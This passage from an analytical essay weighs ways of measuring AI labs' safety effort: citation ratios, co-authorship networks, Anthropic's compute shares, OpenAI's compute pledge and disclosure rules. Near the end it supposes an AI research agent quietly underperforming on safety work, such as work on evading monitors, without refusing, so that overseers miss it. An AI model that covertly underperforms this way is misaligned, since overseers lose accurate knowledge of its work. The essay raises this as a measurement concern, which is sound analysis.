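The same approach could show whether a lab's capabilities researchers use its safety research. The count needs a baseline, because a lab with few safety papers gives its staff little to cite. One way to include it is

preference for safety = safety's share of the citations / safety's share of the papers available to cite

A preference of 1 means that capabilities papers cite the lab's safety papers as often as its other papers. Suppose safety papers are 10% of a lab's earlier work, and its capabilities papers cite that work 1,000 times. If 40 of those citations go to safety papers, the preference is 4% / 10% = 0.4, and the capabilities researchers seem to neglect safety research. But if another 80 go to a disputed paper on human feedback, counting that paper as safety raises the preference to 12% / 10% = 1.2, and the researchers seem to favor safety research.

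No study has calculated this ratio for any AI lab either. The ratio would be especially hard to calculate for Anthropic, which has published little of its capabilities research.

Patents could show whether companies build on safety research in their products. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) matched the references in US patents to papers on responsible AI. It first dropped papers with fewer citations than years since publication, so a five-year-old paper with four citations wouldn't count even if a patent relied on it.

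### Is safety research a separate cluster?

Citations can also show whether safety researchers form their own community. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, used a map of science that groups papers by citation links to trace how safety topics grew within machine learning. Such a map can show that papers on a safety topic cite one another heavily, but not, by itself, whether a particular lab's safety and capabilities researchers read each other's work.

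The most detailed study of separation between research fields compares safety with ethics, not with capabilities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of how researchers receive each other's work. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They classed 2,874 of these papers as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed, and labeled the authors in a similar way. They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

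Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within one community, as were 73.5% of links involving a safety author and 68.2% of links involving an ethics author. These three percentages fit together exactly if every link has a safety author or an ethics author at each end. Yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, so the calculation seems to omit them or assign them to one side. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably go too far when they say that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. The divide is still real, since random pairing would put only about half of the links within a community.

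Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two communities depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most connections lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide. Better evidence of a divide is that chains of at most five co-authorship links connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

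*What Holds AI Safety Together*, a study of 200 hand-picked safety papers from 2015 to 2025, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers but that universities were much better connected to other institutions. It calls the labs "surprisingly insular." A commenter objected that 200 papers is a small sample and that fellowship programs, which borrow mentors from other institutions, might make universities look more central than they are. The labs don't look very isolated in Strauss and colleagues' count, where about a third of the authors on the companies' safety papers came from elsewhere.

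Another commenter asked for the same kind of map for capabilities research, and Roytburg and Miller said they were considering it. No study has yet measured how separate safety and capabilities researchers are, either across the field or within one lab. The same method could be used, with capabilities keywords in place of the ethics keywords. If a lab's safety researchers almost never wrote papers with its capabilities researchers, that could mean that the lab kept the two groups apart, or only that it didn't publish their joint work.

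## How do outside estimates compare with what labs have disclosed?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety research took about 6% of its R&D compute, which is the closest any leading lab has come to publishing a safety share. Other disclosures are older, vaguer or about something else. OpenAI once promised a share of its compute to safety, and Google DeepMind has described how fast one team grew.

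### What Anthropic counted

The 6% covers one week, July 13 to 20, 2026, and is a share of the compute Anthropic uses for AI research and development, which excludes serving customers. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives two reasons why the company calls the figure conservative. Anthropic didn't count safety work as safety research if it also improves capabilities, and it left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers.

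The first choice affects any comparison with paper counts. The largest category of safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected was about better ways of using human feedback, which often make models more useful as well as safer. Much of that research would raise a lab's share of safety papers but not its safety share of compute as Anthropic calculates it.

Leaving out the classifiers is easier to defend. They check live traffic for misuse, so their cost grows with the number of customers, and Dean and Larsen's example disclosure lists them separately. Adding classifiers to the safety total while leaving customer service out of the denominator would overstate safety's share.

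Anthropic's measurement also produced a second figure, about 12%, and press reports disagree about what it means. IT之家 reports that safety research took about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, which is research led by AI systems. EconoTimes describes the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute, which would make the figure unrelated to safety. If IT之家 is right, safety gets a larger share of compute in AI-driven research than in the rest of Anthropic's research. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of R&D compute, safety would take 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest, or 6% overall.

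A single week can also be unusual. Imagine a lab that uses 100 units of compute a week for R&D, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. In the week after the run ends, before the lab reassigns those chips, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% (6 of 60 units). Averages over several months would be much more useful.

### Why compute isn't effort

Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% doesn't directly measure how much effort safety gets. A researcher can spend a month using a few chips to study the inner workings of a small model, while an equally senior colleague uses thousands to test a new training method.

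The 6% may be a better guide to spending, because compute costs so much more than people. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose half of that went to R&D and the company had 1,500 research staff costing $1 million a year each, with 150 of them in safety. Safety would then have 10% of the staff and 6% of the R&D compute. The quarter's R&D compute would cost $5 billion and the staff $375 million, so safety's share of the combined bill would be about 6.3%.

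That is far below the one-third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked companies to spend, but their definition of safety is much broader than Anthropic's. Mixed-purpose research could also explain part of the gap, but it would have to use more than a quarter of all R&D compute to explain all of it.

### Who can check the number

Anthropic published the measurement days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company said it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can compare a claimed compute total with chip purchases and data center records, but there are no similar records for the hours a researcher spends thinking about safety.

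Checking how a lab divides its compute is harder than checking the total. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes regular reports of this split, which outside auditors would verify. The auditors would have to confirm both that the compute they can see is divided as the lab claims and that the lab has no other compute.

Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organizations, who would monitor metrics like these with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The public might see only part of their evidence, judging by an earlier assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic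 redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Outside readers of such a report have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still can't redo the analysis.

Auditors would also need a rule for sorting work into safety and capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work over one that misses some capabilities work. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for slowing AI development, but they are close to the opposite of what an outsider needs to measure safety effort, because they count doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignore research that uses little compute, which may include a lot of the safety work.

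### Anthropic's financial and public benefit reports

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to balance its stockholders' interests with the responsible development of AI, but that duty doesn't set a minimum budget.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, draws ten main conclusions from the filing. They include $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, but no figure for safety staff or spending. He thinks the company downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. If he is right, a filing written for investors is a poor source of evidence on safety effort, since a company may prefer not to advertise a large expense that earns no revenue.

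Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which has a different audience, assesses progress toward five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved." The company's web page introducing the report, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, gives no number for safety staff or spending either. The foreword mostly gives results, such as more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude. Such results may matter more to the public than a budget does, but nobody can tell from them how many people or chips were involved.

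### OpenAI's 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to controlling AI systems smarter than people.

The words "secured to date" make the promise much smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI's chips at the time could supply 100 units of compute a year, and its total supply then tripled every year. On one reading, the safety work gets a fifth of the original chips, or 20 units a year. That is 20% of the total in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. Someone who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect 540 units in the fourth year instead of 20.

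OpenAI may not have met even the smaller version of the pledge. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune that its compute never came close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as the team's co-leader, had also complained publicly about a shortage. These people were close to the team and had reason to be disappointed, but their accounts agree.

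Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge on X in the summer of 2024, after the company had disbanded the team. He described it as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. Dropping the limit to compute secured by July 2023 made the pledge more demanding, but widening it from one research problem to safety in general made it much easier to meet. OpenAI could count misuse classifiers, product testing and human-feedback training toward its 20%, while Anthropic's 6% excludes or mostly excludes them. Readers therefore can't tell from these two figures which company does more.

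### Team sizes and survey answers

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), safety leaders at Google DeepMind, wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that their team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Those rates nearly double a team (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90) but don't show its size, which could have grown from 15 people to 29 or from 30 to 57. They are compatible with both McAleese's outside estimate of 30 for September 2025 and his reader's belief that the team had more than 40. The rates also cover only one team, and other people at the company work on the safety of current Gemini models.

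For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks companies about their safety staffing, and the answers can be easy to misread. Z.ai reported 20 to 30 technical full-time equivalents in 2025 and at least ten in 2026. These figures don't show that the company cut its safety staff, because "at least ten" is a minimum and the newer answer describes a single team.

A better question would be how many full-time equivalents a lab had, on a fixed date, in each of research, model testing, safeguards, policy and security, and how many research staff it had in total. Outsiders could then add up the categories that fit their own definition of safety work, which they can't do when a lab gives only a range for an undefined team.

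### Does any law require disclosure?

No AI law in force in the EU or California requires companies to publish the size of their safety staff or the share of their compute they use for safety.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used to train each model, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation. But the total for training can't be used to work out how much of a lab's research was on safety. Reports under the voluntary Code of Practice are more relevant because they cover the resources of evaluation teams, but they go to the AI Office, not to the public.

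California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. They can comply without saying how many people do this work.

US securities rules require a company that goes public to disclose its number of employees and its total R&D expense, but not how much of either goes to safety. Investors therefore learn the totals that earlier estimates lacked, but the safety figures stay private unless the company volunteers them.

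### Three estimates for Anthropic

Anthropic is the one lab for which outsiders can set a paper count, a headcount and a compute figure side by side.

| Measure | Estimate | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of papers and posts | About 44% | Safety papers from 2023 to 2025, all posts from 2021 to 2025 | Divides the Future of Life Institute's 38 safety papers by Finke's 86 posts, although the two lists contain different documents |
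| Outside headcount | 40 full-time equivalents | September 2025 | McAleese's guess from team pages, profiles and publications |
| Safety share of R&D compute | About 6% | July 13 to 20, 2026 | One week, measured by the company, without mixed-purpose work |
| Safety share of compute in AI-driven R&D | About 12% | Same week | EconoTimes gives the number a different meaning |

The observed odds of safety work equal the true odds times the ratio between the publication rates for safety and capabilities work. Rounding the paper share up to 50% makes the observed odds 1. A compute share of 6% means true odds of 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064. The ratio is therefore

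1 / 0.064 ≈ 16

If safety papers made up 50% of Anthropic's research papers, Anthropic would publish about 16 times as many papers per unit of compute in safety as in other research. If they made up 44%, the ratio would be about 12. If the share were 50% but mixed-purpose work used another 6% of R&D compute and counted as safety, the ratio would be only about 7. These ratios are also uncertain because the paper and compute figures cover different dates, and nobody knows what share of its compute Anthropic used for safety when it produced most of those papers.

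It would be a mistake to read the 16 as a measure of secrecy. It combines two things:

ratio = (fraction of safety results published / fraction of capabilities results published) × (compute per capabilities result / compute per safety result)

A ratio of 16 could arise if a capabilities result takes four times as much compute as a safety result and Anthropic publishes safety results four times as readily. It could also arise if a capabilities result takes 16 times as much compute and Anthropic publishes both kinds equally readily. The second explanation is unlikely because Anthropic's early policy was generally not to publish capabilities research, but the 6% isn't enough to determine how much of the ratio comes from compute per result and how much from willingness to publish.

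The same uncertainty affects converting the compute share into a share of staff. The table shows the staff share that 6% of compute would imply if each capabilities researcher used as much compute as a safety researcher, or two, four or ten times as much. The third column gives the publication ratio per researcher-year, again with a 50% paper share. The last column gives the size of Anthropic's research staff if McAleese's figure of 40 safety researchers is right.

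| Compute per capabilities researcher, relative to a safety researcher | Safety's share of research staff | Ratio of publication rates per researcher-year | Total research staff if 40 work on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6% | 16 | 667 |
| 2 times | 11% | 8 | 353 |
| 4 times | 20% | 4 | 197 |
| 10 times | 39% | 1.6 | 103 |

The last column provides a check on McAleese's estimate. A company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure almost certainly has more than 200 research staff. So if safety researchers use much less compute than their colleagues, as Anthropic's warning suggests, the company must have had far more than 40 of them by July 2026. Ten months of hiring could explain some of the difference, as could people who work on safety part of the time, whom McAleese admitted he might have missed.

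### When AI does the research

These conversions also assume that people do the research, which is less and less true at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* describes "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves."

Anthropic measures this with an index of how much of its R&D work Claude does. According to IT之家, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

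Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude graded its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness, but if the method stayed the same, only a very large grading error could explain the increase.

Other figures sound more dramatic because they measure something narrower. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, but writing code is only part of running a research project. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly through helping researchers,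 and wouldn't have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, though Cotra thinks it already has.

AI agents make author lists harder to interpret. A paper lists five authors whether each of them directs one agent or a hundred. Publication rates also change quickly. If agents let each safety researcher finish two papers a year instead of one, the lab's safety papers double without any new hires. Safety's share of papers stays the same if agents help capabilities researchers just as much, but outsiders can't assume that they do.

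AI agents are probably better suited to some safety research than to the rest. If researchers already know how to measure a failure, such as a model telling users what they want to hear, an agent can try a method, see its score and try again. Research on dangers that nobody can yet measure has no such score, and may still depend mostly on people. A lab's paper count could therefore grow fastest on the safety problems that researchers understand best.

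Day-to-day safety work is changing too, and it rarely produces papers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of its agents' activity each week for a closer look, and that about 50 of these go to human reviewers. Software does nearly all of the sorting, so the effort would look far smaller to someone counting reviewers than to someone counting flagged records.

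Agents need compute to run, so a breakdown of the compute they use could reveal a change in safety's share of labor that a list of employees would miss. Suppose 50 of a lab's 500 researchers, or 10%, work on safety. The lab then adds agents that do as much work as another 500 people, but only 20 people's worth of that work is on safety. Safety's share of the staff stays at 10%, while its share of all labor falls to 70 out of 1,000, or 7%.

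But equal amounts of AI labor may not produce equal amounts of research. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests might do worse on safety research that resembles them, such as teaching another model to evade monitors. If the model didn't openly refuse, the lab might not notice that its work was worse.

Suppose a lab gave 10% of its agents' compute to safety, and its safety agents completed half as much work per unit of compute as its capabilities agents. Safety would then account for about 5% of the completed work, even if the lab reported the 10% accurately.
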